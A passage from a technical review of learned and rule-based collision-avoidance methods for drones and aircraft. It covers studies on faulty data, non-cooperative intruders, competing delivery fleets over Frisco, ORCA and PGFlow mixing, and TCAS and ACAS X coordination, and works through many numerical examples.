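Fremond and colleagues also degraded the agent's data with positioning noise, lost communication and sensor defects. They trained a baseline agent in ideal conditions and other variants with these faults. In non-cooperative traffic, the most resilient variant, which had trained with several kinds of fault, had about a third as many critical safety violations as the baseline. (These are probably NMACs, since Fremond and colleagues also describe the result as a lower NMAC risk.) The variant remained robust in a mix of cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft with "static intent", but had a modest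 weakness when all the traffic was non-cooperative and had "dynamic intent".

A threefold reduction is a large effect, but it compares two agents, one of which had never trained with bad data, so it is not a risk ratio. It could also mean a fall from 30 violations per 1,000 flights to 10 or from 3 to 1, which an aviation regulator would treat very differently.

### Did the agent learn from bad data or from unhelpful neighbours?

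The variant differed from the baseline in that it was trained with faulty data, while the non-cooperative traffic was part of the evaluation. The threefold figure is therefore not evidence that training with non-cooperative aircraft works.

Training on faulty data could prepare an agent in at least two ways for neighbours that take no part in the resolution. One is by teaching it to keep a wider margin. If measured positions are noisy, the true gap may be smaller than the measured one, so the agent learns to aim for a larger gap. If the two drones in the merge example had learned from noisy data to aim for 250 m instead of 190 m, each would provide about 125 m, which is enough to avoid an NMAC at the 100 m threshold even if the other did nothing.

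The other is lost communication, which makes the two kinds of training harder to tell apart. If the link fails in both directions, an aircraft misses its instruction and flies on as before. It then behaves just like a non-cooperative aircraft to its neighbours, so the agent has in effect trained with some. If only the position reports are lost, the aircraft still follows its instructions, and the agent learns only to cope with old data.

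The comparison with the baseline cannot separate these explanations. Separating them would take four training runs, one for each combination of perfect or degraded data with or without non-cooperative aircraft, all tested in the same traffic. Without those runs, it is safer to attribute the improvement to degraded data in general than to exposure to non-cooperative aircraft.

The baseline's poor performance is less surprising. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers more than 82,620 experiments and reports that policies tuned for cooperation in ideal simulators often fail under real-world uncertainty. The study separates robustness (stability under uncertainty) from resilience (the ability to recover from a disruption). For aircraft, resilience is useful only if the recovery comes before the closest approach.

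### Intruders that change course

Static intent most naturally means that an intruder keeps to its plan, and dynamic intent means that it changes its plan in flight. A simulator that Fremond helped to build has two settings that fit this reading. *Evaluating Interoperability of Deconfliction Algorithms in UAS Traffic Management* (Bilgin, Verdoucq and colleagues, 2025) describes a non-cooperative vehicle that either flies directly to its destination without avoiding other vehicles or goes wherever a human operator steers it. This vehicle is non-cooperative but still transmitting, since the other vehicles receive its position and velocity.

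Bilgin and colleagues left this vehicle out of their published runs to keep them repeatable. That is a good reason to leave out a human operator, but a weaker one for the vehicle that flies directly to its destination, since software can repeat that flight exactly.

An intruder with static intent is fairly easy to handle, because a straight-line prediction of its path stays accurate. One that starts to turn soon leaves the predicted path. If it flies at speed $v$ and turns at a constant rate $\omega$, its sideways error after time $t$ is

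$$\frac{v}{\omega}\big(1 - \cos \omega t\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,\omega\,t^2$$

A light aircraft flying at 100 knots in a gentle turn of 1 degree per second is 45 m to the side of its original straight-line path after 10 seconds, 178 m after 20 and 395 m after 30. An agent that acts early therefore has more time to manoeuvre but a much less accurate prediction of the aircraft's position.

This may explain the weakness that Fremond and colleagues found, but the weaker result differed from the robust one in two ways. The intruders changed their plans, and there were no longer any cooperative aircraft among them. In mixed traffic, some neighbours can still make room when an intruder turns unexpectedly. Without them, the controlled aircraft has to respond alone. Either difference, or both together, could be responsible.

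*Reinforcement Learning for UAV Adaptive Conflict Detection and Resolution with VFR-dominated Aircraft* (2026) trains a single drone agent among unpredictable crewed aircraft. Their pilots fly under visual flight rules, avoiding other aircraft by looking out, and the paper models their behaviour as partly random. The agent observes the positions, headings and distance of the aircraft, along with risk warnings and recent avoidance manoeuvres. The reward heavily penalises loss of separation and time spent in a risk zone. After training, the drone flew without collisions and coped with sudden intrusions.

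Like the agent of Li and colleagues, this one had to learn to resolve conflicts alone. But the study used a highly agile drone, and some of the agent's success may come from agility that an air taxi carrying passengers could not use. Random behaviour also leaves out the case where a pilot sees the drone at the last moment and turns the same way.

### Too little time with crewed aircraft

Fremond and colleagues conclude that fitting drones into the existing airspace classes alongside crewed aircraft remains hazardous when a ground-based resolver looks only a short time ahead and has too little time to react.

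An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why. Suppose the service looks 30 seconds ahead, and that detecting the conflict, sending the instruction and waiting for the drone to respond take 10 seconds. If the service can change only speed and flight level, like the 2025 version, those changes have 20 seconds to take effect. In that time, a speed change of 2 m/s shifts the drone's position along its route by 40 m, and a climb at 3 m/s raises it by 60 m. A light aircraft at 120 knots covers a nautical mile in the full 30 seconds. If the two were going to meet at the same height and the light aircraft's pilot also begins to climb, at 500 feet per minute, the aircraft gains 76 m in the 30 seconds and passes only 16 m above the climbing drone, well inside the 100-foot (30 m) vertical threshold for an NMAC.

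Better training cannot add to those 20 seconds. A longer look-ahead can, but the pilot then has more time to do something unexpected.

Some of the simulated scenarios may already have been tried in some form outside the simulator. According to Fremond's academic CV, his doctoral work included mixed-reality trials with crewed and uncrewed traffic, degraded communication and non-cooperative behaviour. The CV entry does not show how well the agents performed.

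Some intruders outside the service's control take evasive action themselves. *Urban air traffic management for collision avoidance with non-cooperative airspace users* (2022) considers air taxis that meet birds and privately flown drones. Private drones in particular are expected to be unable to coordinate a resolution. Most birds do try to avoid an approaching aircraft, and they succeed most often when it is slow and easy to see or hear. Air taxis may cruise at up to 150 knots with quiet electric motors, which makes them harder to notice. An agent that speeds up to pass ahead of a bird may therefore make the bird less likely to get out of the way. A simulator with purely passive intruders would leave out this effect.

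### When only one aircraft does its half

Some hand-written algorithms also assume that both aircraft will act, and their failure is easier to calculate. Bilgin and colleagues tested one from robotics called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). It finds the smallest change, $c$, in the two aircraft's relative velocity that would take them off a collision course, and each aircraft makes half of that change. Bilgin and colleagues note that this works as long as all vehicles use the same strategy.

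If the intruder does nothing, half of the change is still missing. At the next step, ORCA measures the new velocities and again assigns half of what remains to the ownship. Ignoring the movement of the aircraft in the meantime, the part still missing after $n$ decisions is

$$c_n = \frac{c}{2^n}$$

After five decisions, the ownship has made about 97% of the change by itself. If ORCA runs once a second, the fifth decision comes 4 seconds after the first, and the intruder's inaction does little harm. At the 12-second interval of the 2020 agent, the fifth decision would come 48 seconds after the first. By then the aircraft would be much closer together and would need a larger change.

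ORCA therefore corrects for a passive intruder automatically but slowly. A learned agent has no built-in rule for this, and it may correct faster than ORCA or not at all.

Robotics researchers met the same problem early in their work on learned avoidance. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a value function that implicitly encodes cooperative behaviour, so robots can avoid each other without exchanging messages. *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents a policy, trained on many robots at once, that turns raw sensor readings into steering commands. Its successor, *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), reports that such a policy can also steer a single robot through a dense crowd of pedestrians.

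The crowd result is encouraging because pedestrians are not controlled by the robot's network. But pedestrians usually step aside, so the result doesn't really test how the robot handles unresponsive neighbours. A ground robot can also stop and wait.

Whether a trained agent copes with a passive intruder may also depend on the role it has learned. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents to cross paths in a grid world without interfering with each other. The agents settled into asymmetric behaviour, which the title compares to a game from evolutionary biology in which hawks press on and doves yield. A dove can avoid an unresponsive intruder by yielding as usual, but a hawk relies on the intruder to yield, so neither aircraft gives way.

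If the geometry of the encounter determines which aircraft yields, the same agent could be safe with a passive intruder from the left and unsafe with one from the right. An average over all encounters would hide this difference, so evaluators should report results separately for encounters in which the agent would normally yield and those in which it would normally go first.

### How one unresponsive aircraft affects the others

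An ownship that has to resolve a conflict alone needs a larger manoeuvre, which may bring it too close to a third aircraft and cause a secondary conflict. In dense traffic, successive manoeuvres can form patterns that reduce safety. Ribeiro (2023) set out to reduce this problem in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*.

In a simple example of how the effect spreads, drones fly in parallel lanes at one altitude and must stay 60 m apart, the distance below which Bilgin and colleagues count a loss of well clear. An intruder comes head-on down the ownship's lane, and as the two pass, each of the other lanes has a drone level with them. Each of the two moves 30 m to its right if both cooperate, but the ownship moves the full 60 m if the intruder doesn't.

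Let $D$ be the distance between lanes, $R$ the required 60 m and $x$ the size of the first manoeuvre. If each neighbour moves just far enough to restore the required distance, the $k$th neighbour has to move

$$x_k = x - k(D - R)$$

and the chain ends when this reaches zero. The table gives the number of neighbours that have to move and the sum of their movements. When both aircraft cooperate, it includes the neighbours on both sides.

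| Distance between lanes | Both aircraft move 30 m | Only the ownship moves 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 4 neighbours, 60 m in total | 5 neighbours, 150 m in total |
| 80 m | 2 neighbours, 20 m in total | 2 neighbours, 60 m in total |
| 100 m | None | 1 neighbour, 20 m |
| 120 m | None | None |

In wide lanes, the unresponsive intruder affects only the ownship, but in narrow lanes, the disturbance to other aircraft is two and a half to three times as large as when both the intruder and the ownship cooperate. Real drones could also climb or change speed, but changing speed has side effects. In the merge example, slowing to 18 m/s instead of 19 m/s reduces the ownship's lead over a drone behind it by an extra 100 m.

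The chain also depends on the neighbours making room. If none of them do, as in the fully non-cooperative traffic where the agent of Fremond and colleagues was weakest, the ownship's best sideways move is to fly halfway between two lanes. With lanes 70 m apart, that puts it 35 m from both the intruder and a neighbour. It avoids an NMAC under the 15 m threshold that Bilgin and colleagues use, but loses well clear with both aircraft.

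A learned neighbour that trained with copies of itself may fail when it meets an ownship that moves twice as far as usual, simply because the situation is unfamiliar, as in the kitchen experiments of Gessler and colleagues. One unresponsive aircraft could thus cause a failure between two agents that both cooperate and have no conflict with it. Tests with only two aircraft cannot detect this, and larger tests detect it only if they count losses of separation between all pairs of aircraft, including those that the intruder never approaches.

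## What happens when aircraft follow different algorithms?

Few learned agents have encountered intruders that use a different conflict resolution algorithm. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, varied the intersection angles and traffic density during training so that their agent could work in unfamiliar airspace, but a single policy still advised every aircraft. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested what happens when some aircraft follow one policy and the rest follow another.

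### Two delivery fleets over Frisco

Their simulation, set over Frisco, Texas, has two delivery companies with ten drones each. Each company flies two routes of about 10.3 km. The routes merge in pairs, one from each company, and the two merged streams then cross at an intersection. Every 3 seconds, each drone speeds up, holds its speed or slows down. It cannot turn or climb.

Each company uses either a learned policy or a rule-based one, made of if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. Like the 2020 agent of Brittain and colleagues, the learned policies have an attention layer and are trained with PPO. Two learned fleets train at the same time, but each updates its own network from its own drones' experience and has no access to the other's weights. The drones do share their positions and motion, since all are assumed to broadcast Remote ID, the identification signal that the FAA requires.

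In some runs, both companies have the same strong drone, with a top speed of 44.9 m/s and a sensing range of 1,000 m. In others, company B's drone is weaker, with limits of 30.1 m/s and 750 m. Two drones that pass within 100 m of each other count as a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and the simulation removes both. Sharifi and colleagues trained the learned policies for 2,500 episodes, each with about 12 minutes of flight, repeated this with five random seeds, and then ran 300 evaluation episodes.

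| Company A and company B | NMACs per episode | Of these, between companies | Mission time, A and B (minutes) | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unequal drones (B weaker)** | | | | |
| Rules and rules | 0.77 | 0.25 | 5.88 and 7.13 | 82.4% |
| Learned and learned | 0.22 | 0.15 | 7.23 and 8.94 | 80.8% |
| Learned and rules | 0.006 | 0.005 | 6.58 and 7.60 | 86.5% |
| **Equal drones** | | | | |
| Rules and rules | 0.53 | 0.30 | 5.05 and 5.05 | 100% |
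| Learned and learned | 0.30 | 0.26 | 7.42 and 7.54 | 98.4% |
| Learned and rules | 0.14 | 0.13 | 5.46 and 5.02 | 91.9% |

With random speed changes, the unequal fleets had 7.99 NMACs per episode, so even the rules prevent about 90% of them.

Learning reduces NMACs much more within a company than between companies. With unequal drones, NMACs between drones of the same company fall from 0.50 per episode under the rules to 0.05 when both fleets use learned agents, while those between companies fall from 0.25 to 0.15. With equal drones, NMACs between companies fall only from 0.30 to 0.26. Agents that share a network evidently coordinate better with each other than with the other company's drones, even after thousands of episodes together.

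The route layout partly explains this. At each merge, one route belongs to company A and the other to company B, so drones arriving on different routes always come from different companies. At the intersection, only half of the crossing pairs are from different companies. But with unequal drones, all the NMACs of the two learned fleets happen at the intersection, and about three quarters of them are between companies, compared with a third of the intersection NMACs for two rule-based fleets.

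Sharifi and colleagues' description of where conflicts occur does not match their table. They write that with unequal learned fleets, most of the remaining conflicts are at the merges because many drones never reach the intersection. In the table, this case has no NMACs at the merges and 0.22 at the intersection, and 19.55 of the 20 drones complete their missions. The equal drones are the ones with conflicts at the merges. The counts for equal drones are also inconsistent. If each NMAC ends two drones' missions, 0.30 NMACs would leave 19.40 successful missions, but the table gives 19.79. These discrepancies do not change the ranking of the combinations, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences.

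### Is a hand-written partner really safer?

Surprisingly, a learned fleet had far fewer NMACs with a rule-based partner (0.006 per episode) than with a second learned fleet. The difference is unlikely to come from too few test episodes. The table includes entries of 0.001, which are too small for 300 episodes in total, since a single NMAC would then average 0.003. This suggests 300 episodes for each of the five seeds, or 1,500 altogether. If so, the mixed fleets had about 9 NMACs and the two learned fleets about 330.

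Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because the paper does not report the runs separately. The mean of 0.22 for the five learned pairs could come from four pairs that averaged 0.006 and a fifth that averaged 1.08. With equal drones, the advantage of the rule-based partner also shrinks from a factor of 37 to a factor of 2.

If the advantage is real, the main reason may be that the rules do not change during training. A learned fleet with a rule-based partner faces a fixed environment, like the agent that Carroll and colleagues trained with a model of a human player. Two learned fleets each have to adapt to the other's changes, and they may have needed more than 2,500 episodes. Their rewards levelled off after about 1,200, but rare NMACs have little effect on average reward. Freezing one learned fleet and training a new one alongside it would help settle this. If the new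 pair also came close to 0.006, the cause would be the unchanging partner, and its rules would matter less.

The rules may also help. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) describes the same policy in detail. Near a waypoint, a drone slows down for any aircraft ahead of it, whether or not they share a route. At very short range, the faster drone speeds up and the slower one slows down, with a random choice if their speeds are equal. The rule then assigns the opposite action to the intruder. That works between two drones with the same software, but a competitor's drone would not accept the instruction. Sharifi and colleagues do not explain how this rule worked in the mixed runs. If it overrode the learned drones' own choices, some of the safety came from coordination that real competitors would lack.

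The learned policy was tested with the same partner it had trained with. The 0.006 is therefore evidence that a learned policy can adapt to a known partner, but it doesn't show how the policy would perform with an unfamiliar one. The five training runs could be used to check this with little extra computation, since pairing company A's policy from one run with company B's policy from another gives 20 combinations that never trained together.

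Even those drones would have a lot in common, including the network design, the reward and the 3-second clock. Each drone's input would also include only the intruders that will reach the next bottleneck before it does. Chen, Evans and colleagues (2024) explain in *Integrated Conflict Management for UAM with Strategic Demand Capacity Balancing* that when two merging aircraft both see each other, there are two good solutions, and each aircraft does better in the one where the other slows down. If only the follower sees the leader, the only solution left is for the follower to slow down. In their experiments, limiting the input this way made training converge faster.

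The rule works only if the software on both aircraft ranks the same one ahead. Suppose two companies' drones are approaching a merge, a fast one 1,200 m away at 40 m/s and a slow one 800 m away at 25 m/s. The fast drone will arrive after 30 seconds and the slow one after 32. If the fast drone's software ranks aircraft by arrival time and the slow drone's software ranks them by distance, each drone treats itself as the leader and leaves the other out of its input. Both drones follow the rule of yielding to traffic ahead, each by its own ranking, but when the fast one reaches the merge, the slow one is 50 m away, which is an NMAC.

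### Algorithms that have not trained together

Hand-written algorithms allow a cleaner test because they have no training phase in which to adapt to each other. Bilgin and colleagues mixed vehicles using ORCA, in which each vehicle makes half of the smallest change that would resolve a conflict, with vehicles using Potential Guidance Flow (PGFlow). PGFlow treats the airspace like a flowing liquid in which every vehicle is a source that pushes the others away, and a vortex around it makes them turn right. ORCA needs the other vehicles' positions and velocities, while PGFlow needs only their positions. The researchers had the vehicles cross paths near the centre of a circular area and increased the traffic in steps. Mixed traffic performed about as well as traffic using either algorithm alone.

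This is encouraging, although the vehicles flew at only 1 to 5 m/s and had complete, undelayed data on each other. It is also slightly surprising, because the two algorithms can produce conflicting turns. Suppose two drones meet almost head-on, each with the other slightly to its right. For the ORCA drone, the smallest change is a turn to the left, which widens the existing gap. The PGFlow drone turns right, and since the two face each other, both move to the same side. ORCA then recalculates from the other drone's new velocity, and once the PGFlow drone has turned far enough, the smallest change becomes a turn to the right. Frequent recalculation may explain why the two algorithms work together.

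Other combinations, such as the Modified Voltage Potential (MVP) method with ORCA, should agree from the start because they use the same geometry. The *Review of Conflict Resolution Methods for Manned and Unmanned Aviation* from TU Delft directly compares methods and uses MVP to represent the potential-field approach, in which aircraft repel each other like charged particles. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) describes how two MVP aircraft each steer away from the other's predicted position at the closest approach, so their manoeuvres complement each other without messages. If the intruder is going to pass 50 m to the east, the ownship moves west and the intruder moves east. An ORCA aircraft in either role would normally choose the same side, since widening the existing gap is also the smallest change. The two aircraft may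 disagree when the predicted gap is close to zero, because a position error of a few metres can then put the intruder on opposite sides in their calculations.

Algorithms with priority rules mix less well with others. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) describes the Selective Velocity Obstacle, a method in which only the aircraft without right of way manoeuvres. If an aircraft using this method has priority over an ORCA aircraft, it does nothing, and the ORCA aircraft has to resolve the whole conflict, as it does with a passive intruder. If the ORCA aircraft has priority, the two together move further than they need to, but this is safe. The dangerous case is an encounter with an aircraft whose algorithm has different priority rules, because each aircraft's rules may then give it right of way.

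The closest test of trained policies among aircraft using an unfamiliar algorithm involved language models. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei fine-tuned Qwen-Math-7B to choose a speed change from a written description of the traffic, then had it control ten drones among 15 to 20 rule-based ones in three Frisco-style scenarios. The model had never flown with these drones, but it was trained on more than 38,000 decisions made by the same rules, so it had already learned from the algorithm they used. A version trained by imitation matched the rules in 88% of new cases, while one trained with a reward for matching them reached 53%.

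Sharifi, Zongo and Wei conclude that the reward-trained version can coordinate well with itself but is less robust in mixed traffic. The evidence that it coordinates well with itself comes from one scenario, in which it averaged 0.6 NMACs per episode among its own drones and 1.7 with rule-based ones. The imitation version averaged 0.8 and 1.1 in the same two cases. Each average covers ten episodes, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 0.9, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

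The raw counts are also misleading because the model's ten drones form 45 pairs among themselves but 150 to 200 pairs with the rule-based drones. Per pair, the model's drones had fewer NMACs with rule-based drones than with each other in all three scenarios, for both versions of the model, which fits the Frisco result for learned fleets. This correction is only rough, since many of the pairs never come near each other. Neither version was safe. Even with imitation, only 52% to 77% of the model's drones finished without an NMAC.

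None of these studies pairs two learned aircraft policies that had not trained together. A 2022 method by Brittain and Wei for heterogeneous agents is no exception. It belongs to a family of methods in which each agent trains independently, but agents that train this way in one simulator still adapt to each other, as the two Frisco fleets did.

### Who pays for the separation?

Sharifi and colleagues measure fairness by comparing the companies' average mission times, $T_A$ and $T_B$:

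$$F = \left(1 - \frac{|T_A - T_B|}{\max(T_A, T_B)}\right) \times 100\%$$

The fairness score is the shorter mission time divided by the longer one. The paper interprets the lower scores with unequal drones as a bias against the company with the weaker drone. But a slower drone takes longer even in an empty sky. At top speed, the route takes 3.8 minutes with the strong drone and 5.7 with the weak one, which would give a fairness score of 67%. All three unequal combinations score higher than that. Replacing rules with learned policies in both fleets increases mission time by similar proportions, 23% for the strong fleet and 25% for the weak one. Comparing each company's delay with its own time in an empty sky would be more informative.

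Fleets with equal drones make a better test, because any difference in their flight times comes from the policies. The learned fleet took 5.46 minutes per flight and the rule-based fleet took 5.02, which is no slower than the 5.05 minutes it took when paired with another rule-based fleet. Compared with that rule-based pairing, NMACs fell from 0.53 to 0.14 per episode, but the learned fleet took about 25 seconds longer per flight.

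Two learned fleets took about 7.5 minutes, almost 50% longer than two rule-based ones. Sharifi and colleagues nevertheless call two learned fleets more efficient than the mixed pair, because their reward is higher. That reward drops by only 0.0001 points for each 3-second step, so two extra minutes lower it by 0.004, compared with 1 point for an NMAC. A delivery company would probably penalize a two-minute delay more heavily, and a policy trained that way might fly faster and closer to other drones.

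Musavi, Manzoor and Yildiz (2018), in *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, built a simulation to study how safety and performance depend on who is responsible for resolving conflicts between crewed aircraft and drones. The simulation has 188 crewed aircraft, with starting positions taken from real traffic over Colorado, and three large drones that use geometric avoidance algorithms. Making only one side responsible would spare the other the effort, but the pair would have no backup if the responsible aircraft failed to act.

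### Does it pay never to give way?

The results with equal drones amount to a game between the two companies, assuming that the learned fleet retrains for whichever partner it has. If company A uses a learned policy, company B does better with rules, because its flights take 5.02 minutes instead of 7.54 and there are fewer NMACs. If company A uses rules, company B can cut NMACs from 0.53 to 0.14 by switching to a learned policy, but this adds 25 seconds per flight. A company that cares most about safety would accept the delay, but each would prefer the other to be the one delayed. Reddi and Vinnicombe's hawks and doves settled into similarly unequal roles.

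The rule-based drones slow down for traffic ahead, so they are not true hawks, which always speed up. A true hawk's gain can be calculated from the penalties that Chen and colleagues assign to a merge. If both aircraft choose the same action, each loses 1 point. If one holds its speed and the other changes, each loses 0.5. If one speeds up and the other slows down, the first loses nothing and the second loses 0.1 for the delay. The best response to a hawk is therefore to slow down and lose 0.1. The hawk then loses nothing, while two aircraft that take turns slowing down lose 0.05 each on average.

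This gain depends on how rare hawks are. Let $p$ be the share of hawks in the traffic, $C$ the cost of an NMAC and $c$ the cost of slowing down. Suppose that all other aircraft recognise hawks and yield to them, and take turns among themselves. An aircraft then does better as a hawk as long as

$$p < \frac{c/2}{C - c/2}$$

With $C = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the limit is about 5%. Above that, hawks meet each other often enough to lose more than they gain. A realistic penalty for a collision would make the limit far lower, but a company may judge its policy by delivery times and never see an NMAC in its records.

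Hawks also depend on the others yielding. With these values, even a single hawk loses out if the others fail to yield in more than 5% of encounters. A learned agent that trained with copies of itself may well fail to yield that often. Traffic unprepared for hawks is therefore dangerous for everyone but gives hawks little advantage.

Musavi and colleagues train simulated pilots in stages. A level-0 pilot flies straight on. A level-1 pilot trains among level-0 pilots and learns to avoid aircraft that never react. A level-2 pilot trains among level-1 pilots, which already avoid it, so it has less reason to give way. If two level-2 pilots meet, each may wait for the other to give way. When a conflict persists, each pilot can switch levels with a probability of 50%, so two pilots at the same level have an even chance of being at different levels after each attempt.

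The same sequence could occur between companies. If one company trains its drones to cope with aircraft that never yield, a competitor that retrains in the resulting traffic will have its drones rewarded for not yielding, because their missions will be shorter. This could happen without anyone at the second company choosing it, and the policy would look safe in every test until it encountered another policy that doesn't yield.

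## How do two aircraft avoid choosing manoeuvres that conflict?

Two manoeuvres are compatible if together they increase the separation between the aircraft. Neither aircraft can judge this from its own manoeuvre alone. Climbing over an intruder works if the intruder stays level or descends, but makes the conflict worse if the intruder climbs too. *Aircraft Separation Assurance Using Implicit Maneuver Coordination*, from TU Delft, makes a similar point about displays that show pilots where a loss of separation would occur. These displays calculate the dangerous region from the other aircraft's current motion, so the region moves as soon as the other pilot manoeuvres.

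Coordination is any means by which two aircraft arrive at compatible manoeuvres. They can exchange messages, follow a common rule, or have one aircraft adapt to the other.

### Coordination by message

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, describe how TCAS does it. They were helping to develop ACAS X at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and ACAS X uses the same exchange:

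1. The system on one aircraft decides that its pilot should, for example, climb.
2. It sends the other aircraft a "do not climb" message through the Mode S transponder.
3. The other aircraft replies to confirm. From then on, its own system can choose only advisories with a down sense, such as "descend" or "do not climb".
4. The first aircraft repeats the message every second until its advisory ends, and then sends another to cancel the restriction.

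Katz and colleagues call the aircraft with the lower Mode S address the leader, which chooses first, and the other one the follower. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's slightly different account, whichever aircraft chooses a sense first normally keeps it. The address matters only if both choose at about the same time and their choices clash, in which case the aircraft with the higher address has to switch. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the two addresses always differ, so the rule always determines which aircraft switches.

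The link is very reliable. A transponder can repeat a message 6 to 12 times within a tenth of a second, and Asmar and Kochenderfer knew of no coordination failure in TCAS operation up to 2013.

ACAS X enforces the message through costs. It looks up the expected cost of each possible advisory and picks the one with the lowest. In the 2013 version, an NMAC costs 1 and an alert costs 0.0025. When the follower receives "do not climb", its system adds an infinite cost to every advisory with an up sense. If the follower has already issued an advisory, the leader's first advisory must be compatible with it. After that, an incompatible advisory carries an extra cost of 0.025 for the leader, so it can still change the plan when the danger is great enough.

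Asmar and Kochenderfer give an example of why the leader's first choice matters. The follower alerts 2 seconds before the leader. If the leader may ignore the follower's choice, it picks the same sense and forces the follower to switch. Both aircraft then switch once more and pass 15 feet apart vertically. If the leader must respect the follower's choice, they pass 340 feet apart vertically.

They then simulated 500,000 encounters between two equipped aircraft, running each encounter twice so that each aircraft was the leader once. They counted a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically as an NMAC.

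| Equipment and coordination | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Two ACAS X aircraft, no coordination | 0.049 |
| Two ACAS X aircraft, follower must comply | 0.011 |
| The same, and the leader's first advisory must be compatible | 0.0059 |
| Two ACAS X aircraft, all coordination rules | 0.0033 |
| Two TCAS aircraft | 0.0088 |

The uncoordinated ratio is more than five times that of TCAS, though Asmar and Kochenderfer describe it only as over twice as high. It is also higher than in their runs where one of the two ACAS X pilots ignored every advisory (0.029 or 0.038, depending on which pilot), so on average an intruder that manoeuvred to avoid a collision without coordinating was more dangerous than one that did nothing.

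Coordination also worked between different systems. With TCAS on one aircraft and ACAS X on the other, the risk ratio was 0.0037 when ACAS X led and 0.0029 when TCAS led. Both figures are well below the 0.0088 for two TCAS aircraft, and they differ by only about two NMACs per million encounters. The two systems choose their advisories in very different ways, but sharing the messages and having to comply with them was enough, and the two companies' drones over Frisco had no such protocol.

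Jointly optimising both aircraft's decisions gives the best result in principle, but Asmar and Kochenderfer report that an earlier attempt gained little from the added complexity and that simpler schemes outperformed it. ACAS X therefore computes its table as if the intruder had no collision avoidance system and adds coordination afterwards.

ACAS X underestimates how much the other aircraft will help, which is the opposite weakness to that of an agent trained with copies of itself. In one simulated encounter, the follower had begun to comply, but the leader had not yet detected the change. The leader's system assessed its plan as failing, switched sense and later switched back, and the aircraft passed 35 feet apart vertically. When Asmar and Kochenderfer temporarily barred the leader from switching in such cases, the vertical separation increased to 385 feet. They note that the ban makes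 ACAS X a little less robust to an intruder that really isn't complying, because it delays the switch ACAS X would need to make.

Most small private aircraft lack the relatively expensive equipment for this exchange. Asmar and Kochenderfer mention a substitute that uses ADS-B, but it is less reliable than large airliners require.

### Why left and right are harder than up and down

Up is the same direction for both aircraft, so the leader's message follows directly from its choice. If it climbs, it sends "do not climb". Left and right, however, depend on which way each aircraft is facing.

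Suppose two drones fly towards each other on the same line at 20 m/s, one heading north and the other south, and are 600 m apart. To avoid each other, each can turn by 20 degrees. Ignoring the time that a turn takes, the closest distances are:

| Northbound drone | Southbound drone | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turns right | Flies straight on | 104 m |
| Flies straight on | Turns left | 104 m |
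| Turns right | Turns right | 205 m |
| Turns right | Turns left | 0 m |

In the last case, both drones move east and collide after 16 seconds, 109 m to the side of their original line. Either turn alone would have avoided an NMAC at the 100 m threshold.

In a head-on encounter, the aircraft should both turn right or both turn left. In an overtake, they face the same way, so one should turn right and the other left. A leader that turns right therefore has to send "do not turn left" in a head-on encounter and "do not turn right" in an overtake.

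A crossing lies between these two. Suppose a drone flies north at 40 m/s and another approaches from its left at 20 m/s, on a path that converges with the first at 45 degrees. They are 30 seconds from a collision when the fast drone turns right by 5 degrees. If the slow drone turns left by 5 degrees, they pass about 120 m apart, but if it turns right by the same amount, they pass only 77 m apart. If the paths converge at 75 degrees instead, the right turn gives more separation, 104 m compared with 86 m for the left turn.

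For small turns, the switch comes where the slower aircraft's speed equals the faster one's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their headings. That angle depends on the speed ratio and is 60 degrees here. Close to it, a small turn in either direction by the slow drone makes almost no difference, and an error of a few degrees in the measured heading can change the correct message.

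ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger drones, uses a second table to coordinate manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers set up another optimisation problem, in which the system chooses a message based on the positions and velocities of both aircraft. The leader looks up its own turn in the main table, then the message in the coordination table.

### Coordination by a common rule

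If both aircraft know each other's position and velocity, they may be able to coordinate without exchanging a message. In implicit coordination, each aircraft independently applies the same geometric condition, which guarantees that their manoeuvres don't conflict. Narkawicz and Muñoz derived such conditions at NASA and used a computer to check the proofs (*State-Based Implicit Coordination and Applications*, 2011).

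A resolution algorithm is independent if it keeps the aircraft apart when only the ownship manoeuvres and the intruder holds its velocity. Two algorithms are coordinated if they keep the aircraft apart when both manoeuvre at once. In one head-on example, a 20-degree turn in either direction is safe if only one aircraft turns, but an algorithm that turns right and another that turns left are not coordinated.

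For horizontal manoeuvres, let $s$ be the ownship's position minus the intruder's, $v'$ the ownship's new velocity minus the intruder's current velocity, and $D$ the required distance. Provided that the aircraft are still at least $D$ apart, the condition is

$$s \cdot v' \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{D}\,(s \cdot v'^{\perp})\sqrt{\|s\|^2 - D^2}$$

Here $v'^{\perp}$ is $v'$ rotated by 90 degrees to the right, and $\varepsilon$ is $-1$ for passing on the right and $+1$ for passing on the left. Two lines from the ownship are tangent to a circle of radius $D$ around the intruder, one on each side. With $\varepsilon = -1$, the ownship's motion relative to the intruder must follow the right-hand line or point further to the right.

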